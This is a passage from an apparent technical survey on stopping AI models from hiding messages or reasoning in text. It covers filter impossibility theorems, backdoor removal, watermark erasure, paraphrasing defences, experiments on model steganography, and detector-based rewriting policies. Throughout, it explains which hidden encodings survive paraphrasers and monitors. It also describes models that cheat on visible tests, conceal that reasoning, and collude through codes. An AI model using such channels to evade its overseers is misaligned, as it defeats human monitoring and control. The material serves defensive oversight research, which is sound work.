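Even when a difference exists, an overseer may not have the computing time to find it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen the prompts going into a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. They assume the filter runs faster than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use it instead, but would then have to ask whether the filter was trustworthy.

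Their main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough (technically, has high entropy). For every such source, there exist a model and a second source of prompts that can induce the model to produce harmful output. The second source takes about as much computation to run as the first, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The filter may query the model during its own training, but it cannot use the model's internals when it screens prompts. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability.

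The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long, predetermined amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. Cryptographers have good candidates, but no proof that they are secure. If the prompt writer and the model share a secret key, Ball and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). The result then holds against every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model.

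The theorem shows that such a model exists. The authors concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief exploited a seemingly far-fetched flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain and took more than 60 million dollars. The theorem is good evidence against any general guarantee for filters that use little compute, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

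Ball and colleagues also consider an active warden, a filter that may reject a prompt or replace it with any other in the same equivalence class. Their theorem assumes that some undetectable watermark survives every edit the filter may make. A watermark is a statistical mark that a developer hides in a model's output so that someone with the key can recognise it later. Under this assumption, there are a model and a source of prompts, sharing a secret key, for which every polynomial-time filter limited to those edits either rejects the prompt or lets the harmful behaviour through. The filter cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones, so to reject them it would have to reject innocent prompts too.

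Replacing detection with editing is therefore not enough. A watermark may well survive a filter that can only correct spelling or change a limited number of words, and the theorem then applies. It does not cover a filter that can rewrite so freely that no watermark survives. How much the filter has to rewrite depends on how much change a watermark can withstand.

### Removing a fault without finding it

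Shafi Goldwasser, who helped prove the filtering theorem, had worked on a more hopeful case the year before. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) considers a tax authority that buys a model to detect fraudulent tax returns. The model is 90 percent accurate, but its supplier has built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the supplier can trigger with chosen inputs. A customer who pays the supplier learns how to change the address on his return, perhaps from "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", so that the model classifies it as honest. Goldwasser and three co-authors had proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who cannot break standard cryptography.

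The paper compares its defence to washing hands. Soap removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. A rewriter that put every address into one standard form would work the same way against this trigger, although the supplier could have chosen a different one.

Their mathematical version of soap is random self-reduction, which replaces one question with several random questions whose answers determine the original answer. Suppose the correct answer to an input *x* is *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101, the remainder after dividing 7*x* by 101. The user doesn't know the 7, only that the function is linear. A supplier delivers a program *P* that is right on at least 96 of the 101 possible inputs. The user needs the answer for 20, which may be one of the inputs the supplier has corrupted. So the user picks a random number *r*, say 33, and asks for the answers to 53 and 33 instead.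 The program returns 68 and 29, and linearity gives

*f*(20) = *f*(20 + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = 68 − 29 = 39.

This is correct, since 7 × 20 is 140 and the remainder is 39. Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a completely random input, so the chance that it is a corrupted one is at most 5/101. The pair therefore gives a wrong result less than 10 percent of the time. The user repeats the procedure with fresh values of *r* and takes the majority answer. After 15 rounds, the chance that most of the results are wrong is about 3 in 100,000. The user never finds out whether the supplier tampered with input 20.

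For models that take lists of real numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points on a line through the original input, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere among the permitted inputs. They avoid adding a random shift because it could move the input outside the range where the model is accurate. They fit a straight line through the model's answers at the two points, read off its value at the original input, and take the median over many rounds. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions, *n*, and the user needs no new data. Learning a linear function from scratch would take examples in proportion to *n*.

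This makes the answer somewhat less accurate, because the random points tend to lie far from the original one, and small errors in the two answers grow by a factor of about *n*. Within the resulting margin of error, the attacker can still choose the exact answer, so the last digits of a cleaned answer could carry a few hidden bits. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined version of the method prevents him from pushing the answers up or down on average, but he can still affect their spread.

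The defence has two preconditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check on a random sample. The correct answers must also lie close to a function of a known, simple kind, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, and the attacker must have no influence over which function it is. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every defence of this type needs some assumption about the data. Their theorems show that the defence removes backdoors that no efficient test can find, so an overseer can in principle remove what it is too weak to detect. But English prose has no known structure that would let a rewriter work out the clean version of one message from a model's answers to other, random messages.

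One of their negative findings, about an older defence called randomised smoothing, applies more directly to text. Randomised smoothing runs the model on several inputs close to the original and combines the answers. It fails against a backdoor because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all the nearby inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Light paraphrasing has a similar weakness, because if the rewriter changes only a few words, a sender can choose a code in which all the nearby wordings stand for the same payload.

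### Wearing a mark away in small steps

A rewriter can also make a large number of small changes. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that this erases any watermark, even if the attacker doesn't know the key or which watermarking method the developer used. The attacker in their theorem is somebody who wants to pass off a model's text as human, but an active warden would do the same work. The theorem assumes the following:

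- The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and two answers, he can tell whether the second is at least as good as the first.
- He can make random changes, such as replacing a few words, that preserve the quality with some probability ε_pert above zero.
- A chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and a long enough chain ends at an answer that hardly depends on where it began.
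- The detector rarely flags text that somebody wrote without the key. Its false-positive rate is ε_pos.

The attacker starts from the marked text and proposes a random change. He keeps the change if the result is at least as good as the original text and discards it otherwise. He repeats this until the text hardly depends on the starting point. Because none of his steps used the key either, the detector flags the final text no more often than an unmarked text.

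If the text loses its connection with the original after *t* steps, the attacker needs on the order of *t*/ε_pert proposals. In the basic version of the theorem, his chance of success is about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or 45 percent with a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The one half appears because this version assumes the conditions only for texts of at least median quality. If they also hold for nearly all weaker texts, the chance of success rises towards 1 − ε_pos, the highest possible. The reasoning extends from watermarks to payloads of any length. If the final text depends on almost nothing about the original except its quality, Bob can learn almost nothing else about the original from it.

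Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks. Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, wrote the watermarked text as 200-token continuations of news articles. T5-XL, a smaller model trained to fill gaps in sentences, proposed the changes. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, judged the quality, and either a grammar corrector or GPT-3.5 caught errors that the reward model missed. The detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for one watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for another and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. A detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate raises an alarm at about 1.64. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the texts before and after on a scale from −1 to 1. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

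T5-XL could not have written these texts itself. When Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 continuations, GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama 2 version every time. So a model that writes much worse than the sender can still erase the sender's watermark if something else rejects its bad suggestions. Zhang and colleagues also removed two watermarks from images by repainting a small random square 100 times. They call the image results preliminary because the repainting model was only slightly weaker than the models that made the images.

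For an overseer, the attack's main limitation is that it preserves quality but does not try to preserve meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, any essay that would get the same grade will do. That is enough for a student hiding where his essay came from, but an overseer passing on a report about a failed pump cannot substitute an equally well-written report about a blocked valve. The judge must therefore require the same facts as well as the same quality. The changes then lead only to texts that share those facts, so they erase the sender's choice among those texts but leave intact anything the sender encoded in the facts themselves. Hopper and colleagues' bound governs how much information can survive this way.

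Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a single solution and a fixed format. The attacker can't change that answer without making it worse, but the sender can't embed a mark in it for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompt-altering filters. Ball and colleagues assume a watermark that survives the permitted edits, while Zhang and colleagues show that none survives if the edits can lead from any good text to any other. Paraphrasing that keeps the meaning falls between changing a few words and writing a completely new essay, and neither theorem settles that case.

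### What a weak rewriter doesn't understand

However capable the receiver is, it cannot recover information that is no longer in the text. Cachin relies on a standard lemma to this effect: passing two distributions through the same function never increases the relative entropy between them. If the rewriter turns Alice's messages for two different payloads into the same distribution of texts, no receiver can tell which payload she sent, just as no warden can detect a perfectly secure payload. The receiver's greater ability matters only for patterns that the rewriter leaves in place.

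Anderson and Petitcolas described a competition in effort, in which a warden blocks a hidden channel by modelling the communication as well as the prisoners do. Alice finds a channel by analysing the cover a little more thoroughly than an ordinary user would, and a warden who analyses it more thoroughly still can close it. If the overseer is a small model and the sender a large one, the sender has the better analysis.

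Suppose a model writes installation instructions with ten steps, and six consecutive steps could come in any order. Those six steps have 720 possible orders, so the model can hide about 9.5 bits in the order it chooses. A rewriter that can identify which steps are interchangeable could erase those bits by sorting the six steps alphabetically. A weaker rewriter can't work out which steps depend on one another. If it leaves the order alone, the hidden message survives. If it shuffles all ten steps, it erases the message but probably breaks the installation.

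A rewriter doesn't always have to meet the condition that Anderson and Petitcolas set. A warden who edits a letter piece by piece has to know which pieces are interchangeable. A model that reads a paragraph and writes its own version also replaces many of the sender's smaller choices, such as comma placement and sentence length, without having to identify them. This works as long as the model's version doesn't depend on how the sender made those choices.

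In practice, a paraphrase may depend on how the original was worded. A paraphraser works from the original, so terse originals may lead to terse paraphrases. It may also keep unfamiliar terms, odd numbers and variable names because it cannot determine whether they matter. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a rewriter instructed to preserve the summaries' tone would have passed on the applicant's nationality without having any information about it.

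The overseer also has to notice when a rewrite has damaged the content. The theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand* assumes a judge that can recognise quality up to the level of the original text. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, and they note that the watermarked model could serve as the judge. An overseer can't safely use that option, because the watermarked model is the one under suspicion and could reject the changes that would break its hidden code. The judges in their experiment don't represent a weak overseer either, since GPT-3.5 was more capable than the model whose text it checked.

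A judge's small errors add up over many steps. If one accepted change in 100 damages the content, a chain of 100 accepted changes has a 63 percent chance of doing some damage. A stricter judge would accept fewer harmful changes but would also reject harmless ones it failed to understand. The text would then stay closer to the original, and more of the payload could survive.

An overseer can check some kinds of content with little understanding of them. It can run a program's tests after rewriting the code, or put a rewritten formal proof through a proof checker. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, but they let a weak rewriter make bolder changes than it could justify by reading the code. Most advice and analysis can't be checked this way. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain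 characteristics. A faithful rewriter would keep that recommendation because it is part of the plan's content.

A weak overseer will also have trouble telling whether its rewriting has worked. Since it could not read the code before the rewrite, failing to find it afterwards does not show that the code is gone. To check, it would need a reader who knows the code, as in measuring the steganographic gap.

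A stronger rewriter would recognise more of the arbitrary choices and lose less of the content. But as its abilities approach the sender's, it is more likely to be able to read the code, and it could then pass the payload on deliberately. A rewriter that is another copy of the sending model may already have the key.

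## Does paraphrasing remove hidden messages from text that language models write?

In a 2023 experiment, a weak language model paraphrased a stronger model's answers and removed nearly all the information that programs had hidden in them. But later experiments found that models can learn codes in training that paraphrasing does not fully stop, and that information hidden in a text's content survives paraphrasing almost intact.

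### A weak model rewrites a strong one

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) worried in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that if training penalises some kinds of reasoning in the chain of thought, a model might keep the penalised steps and hide them in its phrasing. To show that this could help a model, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further training on 2,000 examples of agreeing with users' political views, which it had to work out from indirect clues. The model agreed with the user 54 percent of the time when it answered immediately, and 80 percent of the time when it had learned to encode an intermediate result in its choice of opening sentence. Random opening sentences gave no improvement, so the gain came from the encoded result. Even with this direct teaching, two of the six training runs failed to produce a model that used the code accurately.

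Because the models of 2023 were poor at hiding information, Roger and Greenblatt tested their defence against programs built to hide it. These programs could call a language model any number of times and share secrets with the receiver in advance. If they hide information at least as well as a model could on its own, the amount they get past the defence is an upper limit on what the model could get past it.

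In each trial, a program answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 rated the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing. In most experiments GPT-4 also wrote the original answers, so the paraphraser was weaker than the model whose text it rewrote. The questions were 256 general requests and 254 mathematics problems. One version of the paraphraser received only the answer, while a "context-aware" version also received the question and kept only what helped to answer it.

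Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from the share *f* of payloads that the decoder recovered perfectly. For payloads of *n* bits, they used

C = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂[(2^*n* − 1)/(1 − *f*)].

For long payloads this is roughly *f* × *n*. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit payload from one answer in 20, the formula gives 1.2 bits per answer. The formula treats every imperfect recovery as a complete failure, so it underestimates the capacity. A decoder that always got 29 of the 30 bits right would score practically zero, although a sender could still get a lot of information through with an error-correcting code. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and found similar results.

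Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Two schemes used 30-bit payloads, and GPT-4's answers were about 1,000 characters long, so these schemes could have carried at most about 30 bits per kilobyte. After paraphrasing, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. At 3 bits per kilobyte, sending a 128-bit key takes about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 words.

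This limit depends on how good the hiding programs were, and they used only a small part of the available capacity. Some schemes used Llama 2 as the sender, and its answers had an entropy of more than 600 bits per kilobyte. Without paraphrasing, a perfectly secure scheme could in principle use nearly all of that to carry a message. Paraphrasing would destroy whatever was hidden in the wording, but a better scheme might hide more of the message in the content. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that advanced models might find strategies in long training runs that people would not think of.

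### Why the paraphraser should be weak

Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information, because one that could read it might copy it into its own version, perhaps by mistaking it for part of the meaning. They expected such a model to preserve the quality of most answers, because rewording a good answer is often easier than writing one. On the mathematics problems, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the weaker model was not simply solving the problems again.

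But a weak paraphraser tends to keep terms that it doesn't understand, so a payload can survive in an invented abbreviation. Roger and Greenblatt give a rough formula for blatant payloads of this kind. Suppose the receiver notices an *n*-bit payload with probability *q*, and the paraphraser independently notices it with the same probability. The payload gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is about

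*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

With *n* = 30 and *q* = 0.9, this comes to 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser catches nine payloads in ten.

To counter this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo score each answer for suspiciousness and penalised high scores. This ruled out the most obvious schemes. An adapted scheme, which checked answers first and replaced any suspicious ones with innocent ones, still got about 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser.

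In other cases the paraphraser may recognise the danger but be unable to remove it. For example, a program might need a large prime for encryption, and the sender could hide a message in its choice of prime. A weak paraphraser may suspect this but be unable to produce another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising answers that are needlessly hard to paraphrase. The overseer could insist on primes from a common cryptographic library, or on the standard textbook example of a concept. Such rules limit the sender's choice of content, which rewording does not affect.

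### Codes that arise in training

The hiding programs that Roger and Greenblatt tested in 2023 were fixed and could not search for a particular paraphraser's weak points. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) instead had language models develop their own codes through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. One method updated the model's parameters, and the other used feedback in the prompt. They found that hidden communication can arise unintentionally when developers specify the reward badly. Neither monitoring the messages nor paraphrasing them fully stopped it.

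This finding is compatible with the large reduction that Roger and Greenblatt measured. Two models coordinating on a yes-or-no decision need only one bit, and the 2023 paraphraser sometimes let more than that through in a single answer. If that bit earns a reward, training will reinforce whatever code carries it, even if the paraphraser destroys everything else. A capacity of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore seriously hinders passing on a long plan, but it may not prevent a model from signalling which of two options to choose.

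### Layout, wording and content

Anwar and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes signals from different parts of a text, using a version of the loan task in which an applicant's nationality determines the decision. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write summaries that signalled the nationality, and to infer the decision from such summaries. They built six signals, each carrying one bit. Two were in the layout and two in the wording, such as active or passive voice. The other two were in the content. One was which risks a summary raised, and the other was whether it presented the applicant's background as a strength or a weakness.

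The original model, without this training, then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each signal under two instructions. The light instruction, which Anwar and colleagues adapted from the prompt for Anthropic's paraphrasing test, was to keep the structure and all the details. The aggressive instruction was to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the meaning. The table gives the share of decisions the receiver got right for each pair of signals. Guessing would give 50 percent.

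| Location of the signal | No paraphrasing | Light paraphrasing | Aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% and 100% | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 100% and 100% | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Content | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Light paraphrasing removed only one of the six signals. The paraphraser was as large as the sender, so the other five more likely survived because of its instructions than because it lacked the ability to remove them. Anthropic's test used similar instructions, which makes it more likely that the test would miss a simple layout code.

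Aggressive paraphrasing greatly weakened the signals in layout and wording, though it also damaged the meaning of about one summary in six. Some of the signal survived even where the receiver's accuracy was lowest, at 38 percent, because a receiver that reversed all its answers would be right 62 percent of the time, which is better than guessing. That signal was a choice between two synonyms, and a paraphraser told to change the wording may often have swapped one for the other.

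Both content signals survived aggressive paraphrasing almost intact, even though at least two-thirds of the word pairs in the paraphrases were new. *Hand and Brain*, presented by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reported that paraphrasing also leaves intact a hidden message carried by what a model chooses to do, as the theory of meaning-preserving rewrites predicts.

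A signal in the wording can also survive paraphrasing. Dimgba and Williams cite research by Kirchenbauer and colleagues showing that some watermarks based on word choice remain detectable after a person or a machine paraphrases the text, if the text is long enough. Detecting a watermark is easier than recovering a message, because the detector needs only one yes-or-no answer from the whole text. The finding still suggests that overseers should measure leakage over everything a receiver reads, since traces too faint to matter in one paragraph can add up over a long document.

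### How much can current models hide?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can hide information without help from a purpose-built program. Both distinguish between hiding a message the model already has and working out a problem in hidden notes. The second is much harder because the model has to use those notes while writing text that appears to be about something else.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could answer an everyday question while hiding a sequence of numbers in the answer by a prescribed method. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5, hid eight single digits correctly every time. The sequences were regular, such as the numbers from 1 to 8, which made them easier to hide than an arbitrary payload. When the test included longer numbers, Opus 4.5 got 79 percent of the numbers right in sequences totaling eight digits, 46 percent at ten digits and 12 percent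 at fifty. No model hid a sequence of 16 or more digits without error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the monitor, did not notice the hidden sequences. Average accuracy rose from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models refused the task more often than their predecessors.

Karpov then asked five models to solve arithmetic problems, equations and mazes in hidden form. A model could usually solve these problems with visible reasoning but not without it. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote a row of 400 full stops. The test with full stops matters because even meaningless text gives a model more computation. The success rate was at most 11 percent for any combination of model and problem type, and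 zero for most.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found the same gap when they trained models for the task. With reinforcement learning, a model learned to hide given values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps, but it never learned to hide a simple five-step calculation reliably. After 760 steps it recorded only 69 percent of the intermediate results correctly, when guessing would have given 50 percent. When they trained models on finished examples instead, several learned hidden reasoning, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to hide a message.

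Most of the codes in these experiments were in the formatting. A rewriter could remove them by putting every text into one standard layout, without paraphrasing.

The exception was a packing problem, in which the model tries several combinations of weighted items and then chooses the best. The model could encode its hidden calculation in the combinations it chose to try. Given only instructions and examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a hidden 24-step problem 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer without any reasoning. A smaller model learned a nine-step version within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger one learned to use this code even when Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer.

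The hidden record in the packing problem is in the content of the text. A paraphraser that restates every attempted combination will therefore pass it on, while a rewriter that keeps only the final packing will remove it. So the models hid reasoning most easily in the kind of encoding that paraphrasing is least able to remove. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. A rewriter can rename variables consistently without changing what a program does, but many other choices affect the result.

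Schulz and colleagues had not seen hidden reasoning in any production model. Their results are reassuring about the models available in July 2026, but they tested the most capable ones only through prompts, with the models' separate reasoning switched off. They used reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models. When only some models learned hidden reasoning, it was usually the more capable ones.

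Hidden reasoning is also fragile. Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the hidden notes of models that had learned to use them. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward and others lost track of the sequence. An active warden could therefore ruin a long hidden calculation by damaging one early step, but only if it intervenes while the model is still reasoning. If it waits until the chain of thought is complete, the model has already used its hidden notes, and only the last result has to survive the rewriting. For this reason, Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points, so that only a few hidden bits could pass from each part to the next.

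### Training with a paraphraser in place

A developer could also use a paraphraser during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025), by the first author of the 2026 experiments, discusses this option. A safety case is a developer's argument that its AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe, and the paper examines what one would need if it relied on reading the model's reasoning. In the arrangement Schulz describes, a second model rewrites the reasoning before the first model continues or gives its answer. Training rewards the first model for correct answers and leaves the paraphraser unchanged.

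This arrangement penalises reasoning that the paraphraser cannot reword accurately. Reinforcement learning may cause a model's language to drift away from ordinary English, as odd phrases that happen to accompany correct answers become more common. If the paraphraser distorts the meaning of such a phrase, the model is more likely to answer wrongly, and training makes the phrase less common.

But the same reward can favour codes that survive paraphrasing. Suppose a model happens to find two ways to leave itself a useful hint, one in its choice between two synonyms and the other in which example it works through first. The paraphraser erases the first hint, so it never helps and earns no reward. The second hint survives, improves the answers and becomes more frequent. Training with a paraphraser could therefore move payloads from the wording into the content, where they are harder to remove.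 Schulz reports that Mathew and colleagues showed that two models under enough training pressure can still collude through a paraphraser meant to stop them.

Roger and Greenblatt had avoided this problem by assuming that the developer would train the paraphraser only after the sending model was finished, so the sender would have no chance to adapt to it.

Schulz's first suggestion for avoiding it is to train without a paraphraser and add one only when the model is in use. If the model performs as well as before, that is some evidence that it doesn't depend on a code in its wording. The model could still depend on a code in the content, because the paraphraser would preserve it.

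If training without a paraphraser does produce hidden reasoning, Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will fail with the second. For example, the first paraphraser might leave certain technical terms unchanged, and the model might learn to use those terms as a code. A second paraphraser that changed those terms would break the code. A search in December 2026 found no published test of this proposal.

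Swapping one paraphraser for another is likely to work better against codes in wording than against codes in content. Two paraphrasers may differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and layout, but both must preserve the facts and the reasoning. A code that depends on which example comes first will survive both unless one of them is allowed to reorder or replace examples. A drop in performance after the swap would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have lost a hidden code or might only be unused to the new paraphraser's style. Researchers could separate these explanations by making the same swap with a model known to have no code.

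Schulz outlines a benchmark that could test such methods. A model learns to write programs and earns a reward when they pass tests it can see. Researchers also run hidden tests to detect when the model starts exploiting the visible ones instead of solving the problem. A monitor reads the chain of thought and penalises any reasoning about cheating, which gives the model an incentive to hide that reasoning. The researchers measure how long they can train before the model cheats without the monitor noticing, and how much the protective method slows the model's progress. Running the benchmark once with the same paraphraser throughout and once with a different one at the end would show whether the swap adds protection.

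Another design, which Schulz credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the work between two models. One writes the reasoning, a fixed paraphraser rewords it, and the other reads a paraphrase and writes the answer. The two models have different parameters, so the answering model does not automatically share the reasoning model's private associations. However, they are trained together on the same reward, so they could develop a shared code. Schulz notes that freezing some of the models in a group makes this harder, because a frozen model cannot learn a new code, but it also limits how much the group can improve.

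Developers can also train the paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model of three billion parameters on the coin-flip reasoning in which code words stand for heads and tails. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap and penalised it if the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by restating the reasoning in terms that a model without the codebook could use, so the hidden information still reaches the receiver but a monitor can read it too. Unlike Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser, which is too weak to read the code, this one learns to translate it. The training required problems with known answers and a model that knew the code, which an overseer facing an unknown code may not have.

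## Should every message be rewritten, or only those a detector flags?

Most messages carry no payload, and every rewrite takes computing time and may introduce an error. An overseer would therefore like to rewrite only the messages that a detector flags, but any payload that the detector misses then arrives intact. The share of payloads that selective rewriting stops is

Pr(flagged, given a payload) × Pr(broken, given a rewrite).

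If the overseer rewrites only flagged messages, even a perfect rewriter can't stop a larger share of payloads than the detector would catch as a passive warden. If the payloads are undetectable in Hopper and colleagues' sense, the detector flags them no more often than it flags clean messages, so it works no better than picking messages at random. An overseer that rewrites 1 percent of clean messages then stops at most 1 percent of the payloads, and to stop 90 percent it has to rewrite at least 90 percent of clean messages.

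### The same rewriter under three policies

Dimgba and Williams measured both factors on the same texts. Two models with seven billion parameters wrote 160 short answers on ten topics. The researchers tried to hide a payload in each answer in three ways: with invisible characters, with synonyms, and by steering the model's choice of each token. The token method carried about one bit per token, and the invisible characters eight bits per answer. The synonym method carried only one to four bits per answer, because few words in a short answer had a suitable substitute. All three methods worked on 104 of the answers, and the receiver could read every payload before any defence was in place.

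The detector combined 17 measurements of each text, most of them based on the probability that two small models assigned to its wording. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. For this comparison, Dimgba and Williams tested the detector only on topics missing from its training data. They used a cautious setting, tuned for a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, and a sensitive one, tuned for the best balance between missed payloads and false alarms. The sanitiser handled the invisible characters, and the two-billion-parameter paraphraser handled everything else that needed rewriting. The table gives the results out of 104.

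| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice payloads broken | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym payloads broken | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character payloads broken | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter was the same in every column, so the whole difference comes from the detector. At the cautious setting, the detector flagged one synonym message and one clean message, so its advantage in Hopper and colleagues' guessing game was zero. Its average over all three kinds of payload looks much better. It caught exactly half, because the scanner found every invisible character and the token method was fairly easy to spot.

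The token method was also clumsier than a skilled sender's would be. One published example contains "schedulING" and "calenders". Dimgba and Williams did not test any scheme that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and the detector would probably do much worse than 51 out of 104 against such a scheme.

"Broken" here means that the receiver failed to recover the complete payload, so part of it could have survived. After rewriting, the decoder for the token method still returned 946 bits in total, but only 49.6 percent were correct, about what guessing would give. A different receiver might have extracted more.

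### A million messages

Suppose a million messages pass through a system and 100 of them carry synonym payloads. If the experiment's rates hold, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Payloads stopped, out of 100 | Clean messages altered, out of 999,900 | Clean messages altered per payload stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 99 | 999,900 | 10,100 |
| Sensitive detector | 69 | 336,500 | 4,900 |
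| Cautious detector | 1 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The cautious detector alters few clean messages overall, but about as many per payload stopped as rewriting everything does. The sensitive detector alters half as many per payload stopped, though it lets 31 payloads through. Rewriting everything instead of using the sensitive detector stops another 30 payloads but alters another 663,000 clean messages, or about 22,000 for each extra payload.

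Whether rewriting every message is worth it depends on what the payloads can do. At one to four bits each, the 99 payloads that get past the cautious detector total 99 to 396 bits, which may be enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The one payload that survives universal rewriting carries at most four bits.

These figures are rough because each rate comes from only 104 texts. A 95 percent confidence interval around one case in 104 runs from 0.02 to 5.2 percent. The cautious detector might therefore stop as many as five of the 100 payloads and alter between about 240 and 52,000 clean messages.

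This problem is well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention.

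Many more false alarms are acceptable when flagged messages are rewritten than when people review them, because each one causes only an unnecessary edit. In the example above, only about one in 4,900 of the sensitive detector's alarms is real. No human could usefully investigate those alarms, but rewriting the flagged messages still stops 69 payloads.

### The harm from an unnecessary edit

The case for selective rewriting depends on how much the edits damage clean text. Dimgba and Williams measured this on 48 clean answers, 16 of which the sensitive detector flagged. They compared each answer before and after rewriting with a similarity score based on a model's internal representation of the text, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.987 across all 48 answers, including the 32 that were not rewritten. Among the 16 rewritten answers, the average was 0.960 and the lowest score was 0.924.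 The answers grew about 7 percent longer on average, and a score for how well they followed the original prompt fell by 0.01.

It is hard to say how much harm these numbers represent, because the same small model rewrote the answers and scored them, and no human readers took part. A similarity score is also a poor measure of whether a particular fact or instruction survived. In one published example, the original advises graduate students to balance academic work with personal life. The rewrite drops that advice and recommends taking breaks, which the original never mentions. This hardly matters in a paragraph about time management, but a similar change to a dosage or a configuration file could do real damage.

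### Harmless edits for everyone, risky edits for some

An overseer can also set different rules for different kinds of edits. From the first day, Metere rewrites every outgoing message with edits that leave the visible text unchanged, such as deleting invisible characters or putting data fields into a standard order. Edits that could damage legitimate content, such as a long block of code or a formatted table, start in an audit mode, in which the software records what it would have done but lets the message through. After seeing what normal traffic looks like, the operator can switch these edits on for one destination at a time.

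In Metere's tests, this default policy removed 60.2 percent of the hidden capacity on average, compared with 100 percent when every stage was active. It completely closed the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order, but left those that used synonyms, spacing, punctuation or encoded blocks of data untouched. The software flagged every message that used these last four methods, but Metere had built it to recognise those methods, so the detection rate is little evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar codes.

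Metere's design also keeps a budget for each destination. The software estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and subtracts them from an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. When the allowance runs out, the software delays or blocks further suspicious messages. This addresses a weakness of judging messages one at a time, where a sender can spread a payload thinly over many of them. But the budget still relies on the estimate, so a payload the software can't detect uses none of the allowance.

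Treating only a random part of the traffic doesn't work well either. Metere tried this on images by cleaning only some of the pixel values that could carry hidden bits. The receiver then reads each bit correctly with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × (share left untouched).

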